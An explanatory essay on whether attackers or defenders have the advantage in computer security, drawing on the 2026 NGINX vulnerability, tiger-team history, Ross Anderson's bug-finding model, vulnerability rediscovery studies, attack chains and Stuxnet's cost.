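# Is defence harder than offence in computer security? The arguments, the evidence and the biases in both

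## What does it mean to say that defence is harder than offence?

Computer security is the work of protecting computers, and the information on them, from people who would misuse them. These attackers include criminals, spies and students. The defenders are everyone who tries to stop them, from the programmers who write the software to the staff who run it. For about fifty years, many specialists have held that attackers have the easier job, but others have always disagreed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviewed the literature and collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the same words for different claims, as the history of a single flaw shows.

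### One flaw, from discovery to fix

NGINX is the most widely deployed web server, a program that receives requests from people's browsers and sends back web pages. In 2008 a mistake entered the part of its code that rewrites web addresses. *NGINX Rift*, by depthfirst, explains that NGINX calculates how much memory a new address will need under one set of assumptions and then writes the address under another. With certain settings, a carefully built request makes the program write past the end of the memory it has set aside. A flaw like this, which could let someone do what the system is meant to prevent, is called a vulnerability. For eighteen years this one was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists because the maker does not yet know of it.

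On 18 April 2026 an AI system built by the security company depthfirst found the flaw. An advisory by Hive Pro (2026), another security firm, records what happened next. Depthfirst reported the flaw on 21 April. F5, the company that maintains NGINX, confirmed it three days later and on 13 May released a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Depthfirst then published the technical details with a proof of concept, a working demonstration that the attack is possible. This made it quicker for anyone to develop an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. On 16 May, three days after the patch, decoy systems run by the firm VulnCheck began to detect attempted attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting critical NGINX vulnerability (CVE-2026-42945)*.

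From that point the contest was between the attackers and each server's owner, because a patch protects only those who install it. Owners are often slow. In August 2026, *Hackers have breached hundreds of Zimbra servers* (Woollacott, 2026) described break-ins at hundreds of mail servers whose owners could have installed the fix weeks before. Sometimes even a prompt owner cannot patch in time. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw attempts to exploit two flaws in PHP, a language many websites use, before any patch was released.

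A red team is a group that a system's owner hires to attack the system and report its weaknesses, so that the owner can learn about them before criminals exploit them. Much of the early evidence for the attacker's advantage came from these groups, which were usually called "tiger teams" in the 1970s.

### Four claims in one saying

Specialists usually express their view by saying that attackers have to be right only once, while defenders have to be right every time. *Five Lies and a Truth*, a talk written against this saying, calls it "the Defender's Dilemma" and objects that it describes only the attacker's first entry into a system, not what comes after. Even for first entry, the saying conflates at least four claims.

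1. A determined search will always find a flaw in a given system.
2. Attacking costs less than defending.
3. Attackers as a group are gaining on defenders.
4. A given victim is likely to suffer serious harm in a given year.

There is good evidence for the claim about flaws, at least for large programs. Apache, another web server, has been in use since the 1990s, and thousands of people have read its code. The Apache HTTP Server Project's *Apache HTTP Server 2.4 vulnerabilities* nevertheless lists 52 vulnerabilities fixed in five releases between December 2025 and November 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Apache Patches Critical HTTP Server RCE Found by Anthropic, Google* that in November the project fixed a critical vulnerability that could have let strangers run their own code on some servers. This evidence does not prove that there is always a flaw, but the current version of such a program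 probably has one.

Even when a flaw exists, finding it may take more effort than exploiting it would be worth. The balance also depends on whether one counts a single owner or all of them. Once the NGINX demonstration was public, an attacker could try it on one server after another with little effort, while each owner had to patch separately. Installing a patch also takes a single owner little effort, so one attacker and one owner may be roughly even, but defence looks hopeless when one attacker is compared with all the owners together.

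Whether attackers are *gaining* is a question about change over time. They could have a large advantage and still be losing it. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) argues that attackers have had the advantage for decades and that defenders may at last be catching up.

Most owners care about the likelihood of serious harm. Healey and Jain quote a security veteran, Rick Howard, who would define winning as a fall in the probability that an organisation suffers a material cyber event in a given year. That probability depends on software quality and on other factors, such as how many attackers are active, how many easier targets they have, and whether the organisation owns anything worth stealing.

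The NGINX flaw shows how much these claims can differ. According to the public notice on Openwall (2026), every open-source version from 0.6.27 to 1.30.0 contained it. VulnCheck counted about 5.7 million servers on the internet running a potentially vulnerable version, but thought attackers could exploit a much smaller number, since the flaw has no effect without a particular combination of settings. Where those settings are present, a single request will crash part of the server, which then restarts, and repeated requests can keep a site down. Running their own code on the machine is harder for attackers, because they must also get past a protection that places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of Critical NGINX Vulnerability Begins* notes that most installations have this protection switched on by default. This is a small example of defence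 in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not give the attacker the goal.

Some invented numbers make the point plainer. Suppose that one server in five has the dangerous settings, that one in twenty of those lacks the memory protection, that attackers reach one in ten of the remainder before the owner patches, and that one break-in in four leads to serious damage. Then

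1/5 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/4,000.

Fifty such flaws in a year, if independent of one another, would raise an owner's risk of serious harm to about 1.2 per cent. Every server in the example has a flaw all year, and almost 99 owners in 100 come to no serious harm. Across 5.7 million servers, however, a risk of one in 4,000 still means 1,425 victims from a single flaw, which is enough to make the news. Someone who reads about the victims and someone who runs an unharmed server can form opposite impressions of the same year, both based on accurate facts.

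The figures would be quite different for a bank that skilled attackers had specifically targeted. These attackers would keep trying after one failed request, and they would search for the one machine with the wrong settings. Any statement about who has the advantage therefore has to specify who is attacking whom, and for what purpose.

### A balance between particular opponents

Scholars of war have a term for this comparison, the offence-defence balance. Applied to computers it means how much attackers must spend to succeed, compared with what defenders must spend to stop them. In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, argued that most writers had asserted a balance in favour of attack without defining it properly. Slayton's own definition brings in what each side stands to gain:

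(value of the attack − cost of the attack), compared with (value of the defence − cost of the defence).

The formula should include value because we can't predict whether an attack will happen from cost alone. Suppose an attack costs a million dollars and the defence against it costs a hundred thousand. The defender spends a tenth as much as the attacker, but the attack is still worth trying if the prize is worth fifty million to the attacker. Slayton's main case is the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, which probably cost the attackers more than the defenders, but both sides valued the prize far above what they spent.

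In a shorter policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton concludes that one can assess the balance between offence and defence only for specific operations between specific adversaries, not for cyberspace as a whole. Slayton attributes most of the apparent advantage of attackers to their simple goals and to poor management by defenders. The brief accepts the usual argument that if vulnerabilities are scattered at random through a system, and one side hunts for them to exploit and the other to patch, then the bigger and more complicated the system, the less likely the defenders are to reach every vulnerability in time. But organisations can improve their odds by checking software for common errors before releasing it, scanning their own machines continually and installing updates. They also have complete access to their own systems, which an outsider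 lacks. Goals matter as much as skill. Copying files from a network is a simple aim, while making a machine in a factory fail in a chosen way takes knowledge of the machine, much of it in the heads of the engineers who run it.

With the NGINX flaw, the balance between offence and defence depends on who the opponents are and what the attacker wants. One request is enough to take down a badly maintained website, but an attacker who wants the customer records of a company that patches within a day needs much more, and may never get them.

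Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and a former White House official, thinks that looking at pairs of opponents is too narrow. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) distinguishes five levels at which people judge the balance: a single system, one attacker against one defender, the ongoing contest between rival operators, the campaigns of one state against another, and the whole of cyberspace. Slayton's work is about the second level. Healey is worried about the last, where a single piece of work by an attacker can reach many victims. In 2021, for example, a flaw in log4j, a small component inside many other programs, affected hundreds of millions of devices. Healey adds that drawing general lessons from Stuxnet is like studying the world's car industry through Rolls-Royce.

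That last complaint is fair, but it counts more against the choice of example than against Slayton's definition. An advantage across the whole internet is still a sum over many attackers and defenders, and it will change if enough defenders start installing patches. Healey can be right that the sum has favoured attackers for decades, and Slayton can be right that nothing in the nature of computers makes this permanent. Neither position supports a conclusion about a particular defender, who may be far better or far worse off than the average.

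### From locked rooms to the internet

At first hardly anybody thought computers were hard to defend. They were expensive, so their owners kept them in guarded rooms, and users handed in their programs on punched cards and came back for the results. Schafer writes in *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* that in those days "there was no computer security problem". But in the early 1960s Earl Boebert used a flaw at Stanford University to plant a hidden program in memory, which he later called a "locked room mystery".

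MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace American military concern about computer security to time-sharing systems, which let several people use one machine at once from terminals in other rooms or buildings. By 1963 a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could serve 24 users over telephone lines. Strangers' programs now shared the same memory. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a conference that designers must consider such programs hostile, and in 1970 a Defense Department panel under the computer scientist Willis Ware concluded that existing technology could not secure a system open to users without clearance.

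In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) remarked that none of the tiger teams' known attempts to break into systems had failed. But Anderson considered the teams a poor test, because the result depended on who was on the team, and a team's failure would show only that the system's security was unknown. Similarly, failing to find a flaw does not refute the claim that one always exists, even though finding one is taken to confirm it.

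Roger Schell, the officer who commissioned that study, had served on such teams himself and describes their work in *Computer Security* (1979). On one IBM machine that held sensitive procurement data, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it. In Multics, the best-designed system they encountered, they planted a secret entrance of fewer than ten instructions among 100,000, and the manufacturer could not find it even after learning it was there. The manufacturer's corrections for the flaws the team had reported also introduced a new one. In every case Schell took part in, his team found serious weaknesses within hours or days.

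An early version of the famous saying came out of this experience. The designer must find and patch every hole, Schell wrote, while "the enemy need find (and exploit) but one remaining hole". He was describing one method of defence, which was to let people break in, patch the holes they found and declare the system secure. Schell believed that defence could win if systems were built differently. He recommended the security kernel, a small set of instructions through which every request for information must pass, and whose design mathematicians can prove sound. The Air Force had just cancelled its work on the idea, and Schell wanted it to resume.

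The tiger teams' record is good evidence that the computers of the 1970s had flaws that took little effort to find. It is much weaker evidence of how often real enemies broke in. The teams started as legitimate users of the machines, and Schell could not cite a captured Soviet agent. He thought it foolish to wait for one, since a successful spy would leave no trace.

The internet let anyone with a connection attack a computer that once only people in the same building could reach. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread through much of the early network. By 1991, as Healey recounts, the US National Research Council was describing the advantage as "heavily to the attacker". The reasons for that advantage had also changed. In a set of slides, *Is Defense Winning?*, Healey, Jain and Dab (2024) call the line that an attacker only has to be right once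 a simplification. They instead blame a network that nobody designed for security, software that vendors ship in an insecure state, and countless single points whose failure brings down many systems at once. Schell had worried about the number of holes in one machine, but by the 1990s people worried as much about the number of machines with the same hole.

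## Why do many specialists believe that attackers have the advantage?

In 2001 Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* expressed Schell's warning about the one remaining hole as a calculation. (This Anderson was a computer scientist at Cambridge, not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study.) Researchers have since measured two of the things that his half-page calculation assumes.

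### Two men looking for bugs

Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get the list of informers in Belfast. Brian's job is to stop him. The computer runs a large program such as Windows 2000, which for the sake of argument contains a million bugs, meaning mistakes of any kind. A tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular bug. Paddy has a day job and can manage 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him the benefit of 10 million hours, 10,000 times as many as Paddy.

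Call the number of bugs N, the average time to find one of them M, Paddy's hours t and Brian's hours T. Suppose that every hour of testing has a chance of 1/M of turning up any particular bug, whatever the tester has done before. The chance that a bug is still hidden after t hours is then (1 − 1/M)^t, which for a large M is almost exactly e^(−t/M). So Paddy finds a given bug with probability 1 − e^(−t/M), and Brian misses it with probability e^(−T/M). If the two searches are independent, we can multiply these probabilities. Over all N bugs, the expected number that Paddy holds and Brian has not fixed is

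N × (1 − e^(−t/M)) × e^(−T/M).

With the figures above, this comes to

1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−0.000001)) × e^(−0.01) ≈ 1 × 0.99 = 0.99.

Paddy, the attacker, finds about one bug a year, and the huge effort of Brian, the defender, lowers that number by only 1%. Paddy can use any of the million bugs, but Brian has to find the same one Paddy found, without knowing which it is. Finding a particular bug takes a billion hours, and Brian has a hundredth of that.

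Anderson's original figures are different. He wrote that Brian finds 100,000 bugs in the year and has a 10 per cent chance of having found Paddy's, but ten million hours of testing would give only about 10,000 bugs and a 1 per cent chance. The printed figures fit 100 million hours, so a zero was probably left out. The conclusion barely changes, because even if Brian had 100 million hours, the expected number of Paddy's bugs that he had not found would still be 0.90.

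Paddy's expected number of unfixed bugs after a year is 0.99, which gives him about a 63 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.99)) of holding at least one. If both men carry on for ten years, he can expect to hold nine, and the chance that he has none is about one in 8,500. Brian would need about 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 4.6 million for every hour of Paddy's, to bring the first year's 0.99 down to 0.01. These figures assume that Microsoft fixes each bug as soon as Brian reports it, but Anderson joked that the company would long since have stopped reading his reports.

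### Three ways out

Anderson considered three ways in which a defender might escape, and the formula shows how much each would help.

Perhaps only one bug in a hundred matters for security. N, the number of useful bugs, then falls to 10,000, and Paddy would need about a century to find one alone. He can make up for this by recruiting 100 volunteers or by trading discoveries with other groups. Brian still loses, even though he now has to outwork his opponents by only 100 to one instead of 10,000 to one.

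A single fix may also remove a whole class of bugs. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, which are much like the NGINX flaw, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove them all without anyone having to find each one. That would halve the number of bugs Paddy can expect to hold, a much better result for the effort than Brian gets from testing. But such fixes would have to remove 99 bugs in every 100 to bring that number down to 0.01.

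The third escape is to make the critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Suppose that this part is one ten-thousandth of the program and, with the same density of bugs as the rest, contains 100 of them. Both men now concentrate on it, so each bug takes 100,000 hours to find instead of a billion. Paddy still finds about one bug a year. But Brian's 10 million hours are now 100 times as long as it takes to find a given bug, so the chance that he has missed Paddy's is e^(−100), which is effectively zero.

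Under this arithmetic, defence is quite possible for anyone who can keep the critical part small, which is why Schell wanted the Air Force to build a security kernel. Anderson agreed that it would work but doubted that companies would sell such systems, because they make work harder for application developers.

### Do different searchers find different bugs?

The calculation assumes, as Anderson put it, that "different testers find different bugs". If Brian tended to look in the same places as Paddy, his chance of having found Paddy's bug would be much higher than 1 per cent. In 2017 two research teams published measurements of how often different people find the same bug. They were mainly interested in spy agencies, which keep some zero-days secret in order to use them. This is safer if others are unlikely to find the same flaw.

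In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined records of the more serious vulnerabilities in four widely used programs: the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android, and OpenSSL, which encrypts web traffic. They counted how many a second finder also reported, usually before the fix became public.

| Program | Years | Vulnerabilities | Share with a second finder |
|---|---|---|---|
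| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of second reports of the same flaw came within a month of the first. Earlier estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered were lower, such as just under 8 per cent for Microsoft's products between 2002 and 2004.

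These rates are probably too low. Once a fix is out, hardly anybody reports the same flaw again, and criminals do not report their discoveries at all. Record-keeping is also poor. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years, yet OpenSSL's own page credits only one of them. Shared research also inflates the rates somewhat, because researchers read each other's work and then search where others have found flaws, so not every second discovery is independent.

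The other team, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied a private collection of zero-days and the exploits written for them. *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents the results. According to Herr and colleagues, the collection held 207 vulnerabilities gathered over 14 years, although accurate dates existed for only about 127. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders discovered and published 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. It also reports that 40 per cent became public over the whole life of the collection and that the average flaw lasted 6.9 years.

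Not everybody in the trade believed this. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, said that the average shelf life was nearer to one year, and three at most. Herr and colleagues also thought RAND's rediscovery rate was too low, but much of the gap must come from the samples. The private collection contained flaws that skilled people had chosen for use in attacks, while the Chrome and Android records contain whatever anyone reported. Herr and Ablon (2017) said in a joint conference talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, that the length of time also matters.

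Either rate can replace Brian's 1 per cent in the formula. If defenders rediscover 5.7 per cent of an attacker's flaws in a year, Paddy's expected holding is 0.94. At the overall rate of 12.7 per cent it is 0.87, and at Android's 21.9 per cent it is 0.78. The premise is therefore too strong as stated, since real searchers overlap six to twenty times as much as Paddy and Brian do, but it is close enough to true to support the conclusion. To overturn that conclusion, defenders would need to find nearly all of the attacker's flaws, and no study has found an overlap close to that.

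The model also assumes, less plausibly, that all bugs are equally hard to find, when some are evidently easier to find than others. In the RAND collection, a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5 years, according to a summary in Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*. Bugcrowd, a company that pays people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of its most severe vulnerabilities had a second finder, compared with 28.1 per cent of those one step less severe.

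This counts against the most striking part of Anderson's conclusion, that even an attacker with very modest resources can break any large system. An amateur will mostly find easy bugs, which Brian has already found. If Brian already knows about nine out of ten of the bugs Paddy finds, Paddy can expect one useful bug every ten years instead of one a year. A well-funded intelligence agency has the money to look for hard bugs, so the overlap reduces its useful finds much less.

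AI has recently increased the overlap between the flaws that different researchers find. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "enormous duplication" in the reports sent to the project's security list (GamingOnLinux, 2026). Researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. By the end of November the developers had rewritten their reporting rules (Pogorelec, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, 2026). Flaws found with AI now go through a public process from the start. Rudra explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026) that when so many people find the same bug so quickly, keeping it secret only delays the fix.

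A rough figure for this new overlap comes from OpenAI, which announced in November 2026 that an unreleased model had searched the Linux kernel, the core of the system, and written working exploits for 948 different flaws. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already discussing a third of these in public. Even at that rate, a bug that Paddy found would have a two-thirds chance of being unknown to the defender. If two searchers used exactly the same tool on the same code, though, the premise would fail altogether, because a defender who ran the tool first would find whatever the attacker was going to find.

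### Does the stock of flaws run down?

Even if attackers get to a particular bug first, defenders can still win in the long run if the supply of bugs is limited and defenders remove them faster than programmers add new ones. Experts disagree about the size of that supply. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) quotes Dan Geer, who thinks vulnerabilities are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market, and Bruce Schneier, who calls them plentiful but unevenly spread. The paper concludes that any modern software in use always has more vulnerabilities to find.

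In 2004 Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for signs that the supply was shrinking. He took four operating systems, among them Windows NT 4.0 with 111 known vulnerabilities and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, and plotted how many came to light in each quarter after release. If the stock were running down, the numbers should have fallen. He found no significant fall in any of the four. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they first appeared in a program, and of the four years he tested only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, the stock took roughly three years to halve. (The paper gives two and a half years in one place and three and a half in another, and the fitted curve implies 2.8.)

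Rescorla drew an uncomfortable conclusion about the usual practice of finding flaws and publishing them with a patch. Publication has a cost, as the attacks on unpatched NGINX servers showed. Call this cost C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which happens with some probability p. In that case the attacker does damage in private, C_priv, until the secret comes out, and then the public cost follows anyway. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

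p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose that p is 0.4, the share of the RAND collection that eventually became public. Publication would then be worthwhile only if the private damage were more than one and a half times the public damage. If the stock of vulnerabilities does not shrink at all, p is close to zero and publication is hardly ever worthwhile, so on this view defenders gain almost nothing from their main activity.

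Two years later, Ozment and Schechter used better data and reached a different conclusion in *Milk or Wine*. The database Rescorla used did not reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each flaw by hand through the source code of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Their study covered seven and a half years, from 1998 to 2005, and concentrated on the flaws present at the start. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the reports and estimated that 67.6 per cent of the original flaws had been found by the end.

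That averages about 14 per cent of the remaining flaws each year, compared with 1 per cent for Brian. Even so, half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to surface, and if the model is right, about 40 were still unreported after seven and a half years of attention from unusually careful programmers. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became more secure, but their new code was not necessarily safer than the old. Flaws can therefore become rarer in code that people leave alone, but every new feature adds more.

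All of these studies share a weakness. The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws there are, and nobody records the effort. A steady rate of discovery could mean that the supply is endless, or that more and more people are searching a shrinking one. A falling rate could mean that fewer people are looking. Linux shows how large this effect can be. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed around 500 recorded vulnerabilities, while release 7.2 fixed more than 1,500, according to the Russian-language report *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux and published the figures, confirmed that they count flaws fixed, not flaws newly introduced. The number rose because people had acquired better tools for finding flaws.

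Thousands of people had examined the Linux kernel over more than thirty years, yet OpenAI's model found 948 exploitable flaws in it, over 600 of which nobody was discussing in public. Kovacs (2026) reported in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* that each flaw cost about $1,280 to find and exploit. Most were useful only to someone who already had access to the machine, since they give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. Even so, for a program of that size, Anderson's claim that there are too many flaws for defenders to find them all held true for the two decades after he made it.

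### One attack against all attacks

Some specialists think the attacker's advantage is a matter of logic, whatever the number of bugs. Ramos and Kreinovich, in *Why Cyberattacks Are Easier Than Cyberdefense*, give the argument in its purest form. Write S(a, s) for the statement that attack a succeeds against system s. An attacker faces a given system and needs to find one attack that works:

there is an a such that S(a, s).

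A defender has to find a system on which every attack fails:

there is an s such that, for all a, not S(a, s).

In the theory of computation, the added "for all" puts the defender's problem in a class one level above the attacker's. The attacker's problem belongs to a class called NP, in which a proposed answer is quick to check, in this case by launching the attack. The defender's problem belongs to Σ₂P, because there is no obvious quick way to check a proposed system against every possible attack. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂P are harder than any in NP, though nobody has proved it.

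The NP argument restates the old saying neatly, but it shows much less about real systems than the paper's title suggests. A problem is not easy just because it is in NP. Finding the secret key to a modern cipher also has the form "there is an a that works", and anyone can check a guess instantly, yet ciphers protect bank transfers because nobody can find the right key in time. The argument also does not show that a given system has a successful attack to find.

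The classes also describe the worst cases, which defenders do not have to defend because they choose what to build. A defender can look for a system *together with a proof* that no attack on it can succeed. Checking a proof is quick, so the defender, like the attacker, is then looking for one thing that passes a test, and the "for all" no longer puts the problem in a higher class. This works only for systems simple enough to have a proof of manageable length, and only against attacks that the mathematicians thought to include in their description of the machine. Schell had this approach in mind, and it resembles the third of Anderson's escape routes.

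Finally, "all attacks" includes many that nobody will ever think of or be able to afford. An owner who defeats every attack that costs less than the prize is worth still fails the standard of Ramos and Kreinovich, despite having succeeded by any other standard. Their argument explains why a tiger team's failure to break in proves so little, but it cannot show how often attackers win.

### Many machines with the same hole

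Attackers can also use one flaw against many victims, which is Healey's concern. If Paddy's bug opened 18,000 computers, his 1,000 hours of searching would average about three minutes per computer. The worms Nimda and Slammer, which spread across the internet in the early 2000s, needed little information about the machines they reached, because nearly all of those machines ran Windows and had the same vulnerabilities. Healey cites simulations in which failures became far more likely to cascade from machine to machine once 43 per cent of the machines shared a single exploitable flaw, and Windows had a much larger share than that.

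Shared software also gives governments a reason to leave holes open. Anderson asked readers to imagine running an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a hole in Windows 2000. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. Because everyone runs the same program, the agency cannot close the hole at home and leave it open abroad. He thought small countries would be even more tempted to keep quiet, because they have fewer citizens to protect and more foreigners to spy on.

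But defenders also gain from sharing software. When F5 fixed NGINX, one patch protected every owner who installed it, and Healey wants more defences that work on this scale, such as Windows Update. Defenders also share the work of finding flaws. If the world ran a hundred different operating systems instead of a few, a single flaw would expose far fewer machines, but each system would get perhaps a hundredth of the defenders' testing. An attacker who cared about one particular victim could still spend all his time on that victim's system, so variety would help against worms but do little for Brian, who has one computer to protect from one determined man.

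An attack that exposes thousands of victims does not necessarily harm them all. For example, Russian spies got into SolarWinds, a company whose software other organisations used to manage their networks, and through it gained a way into 18,000 of its customers. Healey notes that one could equally well count the operation as 110 intrusions, because that is the number of organisations in which the spies went further.

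## What does an attacker have to get right?

The Russian spies who broke in through SolarWinds still had more to do once they were inside. An intruder who wants a company's customer records usually has to work out which machine they have reached, get administrator privileges, find the machine that holds the records and copy them out, all without anyone noticing. Specialists call this series of steps, from first entry to final goal, an attack chain, and some think its length gives the defender the advantage.

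David Bianco, who works on detecting intrusions, reversed the old saying in *Five Lies and a Truth*, arguing that attackers have to get the entire attack right, while "defenders only need to detect once". In his view, even a zero-day gives an attacker no more than a foothold. Defenders can't recognise an attack on an unknown flaw, but they can recognise what tends to follow, such as a receptionist's computer trying to open the payroll database at three in the morning. Attackers caught this way must also replace whatever gave them away before they try again, which takes time and money.

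### Defences that leave the flaw in place

Alex Gaynor, a software engineer, made a related complaint in 2018 in *The worst truism in information security*. If a single flaw makes a system insecure, then no large system is secure, because they all have flaws, and nothing short of perfection is worth the effort. Gaynor thinks skilled practitioners reason more like economists and consider defenders to be winning as long as finding a flaw and using it undetected costs more than the assets are worth. On this view, several common defences are valuable even though none of them removes a flaw.

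One obstacle for an attacker is isolation. Programmers can run the part of a browser that handles strangers' web pages in a sandbox, a compartment with very few rights. An attacker who takes over that part still cannot read the owner's files, and needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

Defenders can also make stolen data less useful. Careful website operators store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse, and the website repeats the calculation whenever somebody logs in. A thief who copies the file has to guess passwords and test them one by one, which soon reveals obvious passwords but not long random ones.

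Exploit mitigations make a flaw harder to use. One example is the unpredictable memory positions that protected most NGINX servers. Another is Control Flow Integrity, which checks that a running program jumps only to places its programmers intended. An attacker who has overwritten some memory may then be able to crash the program but not take it over.

Finally, defenders can assume that some break-ins will succeed, watch for intruders and throw them out. Attackers must then either work slowly and carefully, which takes more skill, or risk being discovered before they get what they came for.

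Gaynor adds a warning that applies to all four. An owner who thinks in terms of cost can misjudge it. Developers in particular tend to overestimate how hard their mitigations are to get around, so he recommends hiring a red team to find out. A company can also misjudge who will attack it. If it has planned for amateurs and is attacked by Russian military intelligence, its calculations will be worthless, and it may not realise that they are.

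### Five steps at 80 per cent

How much a long chain helps the defender depends on what happens when a step fails. Suppose that an attack has five steps and that the intruder has an 80 per cent chance of completing each one. With a single attempt, the chance of reaching the goal is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

An intruder who is likely to succeed at each step of an attack can still be likely to fail overall, because every step has to work. With an 80 per cent chance at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is 33 per cent. Modest improvements in defence also compound, so cutting the chance at each step to 60 per cent reduces the overall chance to 8 per cent.

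Now let the intruder start again from the beginning, up to five times, at no cost and with each attempt independent of the others. The chance that at least one attempt gets all the way through is

1 − (1 − 0.33)⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Five gangs with one attempt each would have the same chance between them. So an owner who catches and expels every gang that slips up is still likely to be broken into if many gangs try, unless the owner learns from the early ones and closes the route they used.

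If the defender notices the first failed step and shuts the only intruder out for good, the chance of success stays at 33 per cent. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the defender notices each failure with probability c, and an intruder whose failure goes unnoticed can try the step again from the same position. The chance of completing a step before getting caught is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2c), and the chance of completing all five is that number to the fifth power.

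| Situation | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Defender notices every failed step and ends the campaign | 33% |
| Defender notices half of failed steps | 55% |
| Defender notices one failed step in ten | 88% |
| Five free, independent attempts from the beginning | 86% |
| One stolen password opens every inner layer | about 80% |

The last row shows what happens when layers fail together. If the first step gives the intruder an administrator's password that works on every machine, the other four barriers no longer offer any protection, and the chance of success goes back towards 80 per cent. With five attempts and no penalty for failure, it rises to 99.97 per cent. An attacker has to be right only once when failure has no consequences, nobody is watching, and only one barrier matters. Bianco's version of the saying holds when inner barriers are separate and somebody reacts to the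 alarm.

Both sets of conditions occur in practice. Bellovin's *The Economics of Cyberwar* describes a break-in at a US Navy network, attributed to Iran. The intruders used a common technique that tricks a website into passing commands to its database, and once inside they apparently met little internal security. Bellovin still thinks that defence can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

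To "detect once" is also harder than it seems. Staff have to pick out the real sign from many harmless ones, understand it, and act before the attacker completes the last step, such as stealing records. Some attacks have hardly any chain of steps to interrupt. For example, a single request can crash a badly configured NGINX server. After studying attackers' behaviour for three years, Groš (2021) concluded in *Myths and Misconceptions about Attackers and Attacks* that attackers do have the upper hand but also have to work under uncertainty.

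### What Stuxnet cost

Stuxnet is the best-documented case of an attack that relied on a long chain of steps. The computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Its makers had to get it onto machines that were not connected to the internet, make it spread to the right controllers, and have those controllers run the centrifuges in a harmful way without the engineers realising what was causing the trouble.

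Slayton thinks Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and estimates that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. The greatest expense was intelligence. The attackers needed people on the ground to find out the methods and settings Iran used to control the pressure in its centrifuges.

Nobody outside the governments involved knows what Stuxnet cost in total. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, estimated early on that development cost about ten million dollars. He expected the attack to delay Iran's nuclear programme by about two years, roughly the delay an Israeli official had predicted from an air strike, at a fraction of the price. The political scientist Jon Lindsay uses a much larger figure in *A Cyber Disagreement* (Lindsay and Kello, 2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello. He cites the $300 million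 that the Bush administration reportedly authorised for joint covert projects against the programme. Some of that money may have paid for other projects, but the figure leaves out the staff and experience that the intelligence agencies already had.

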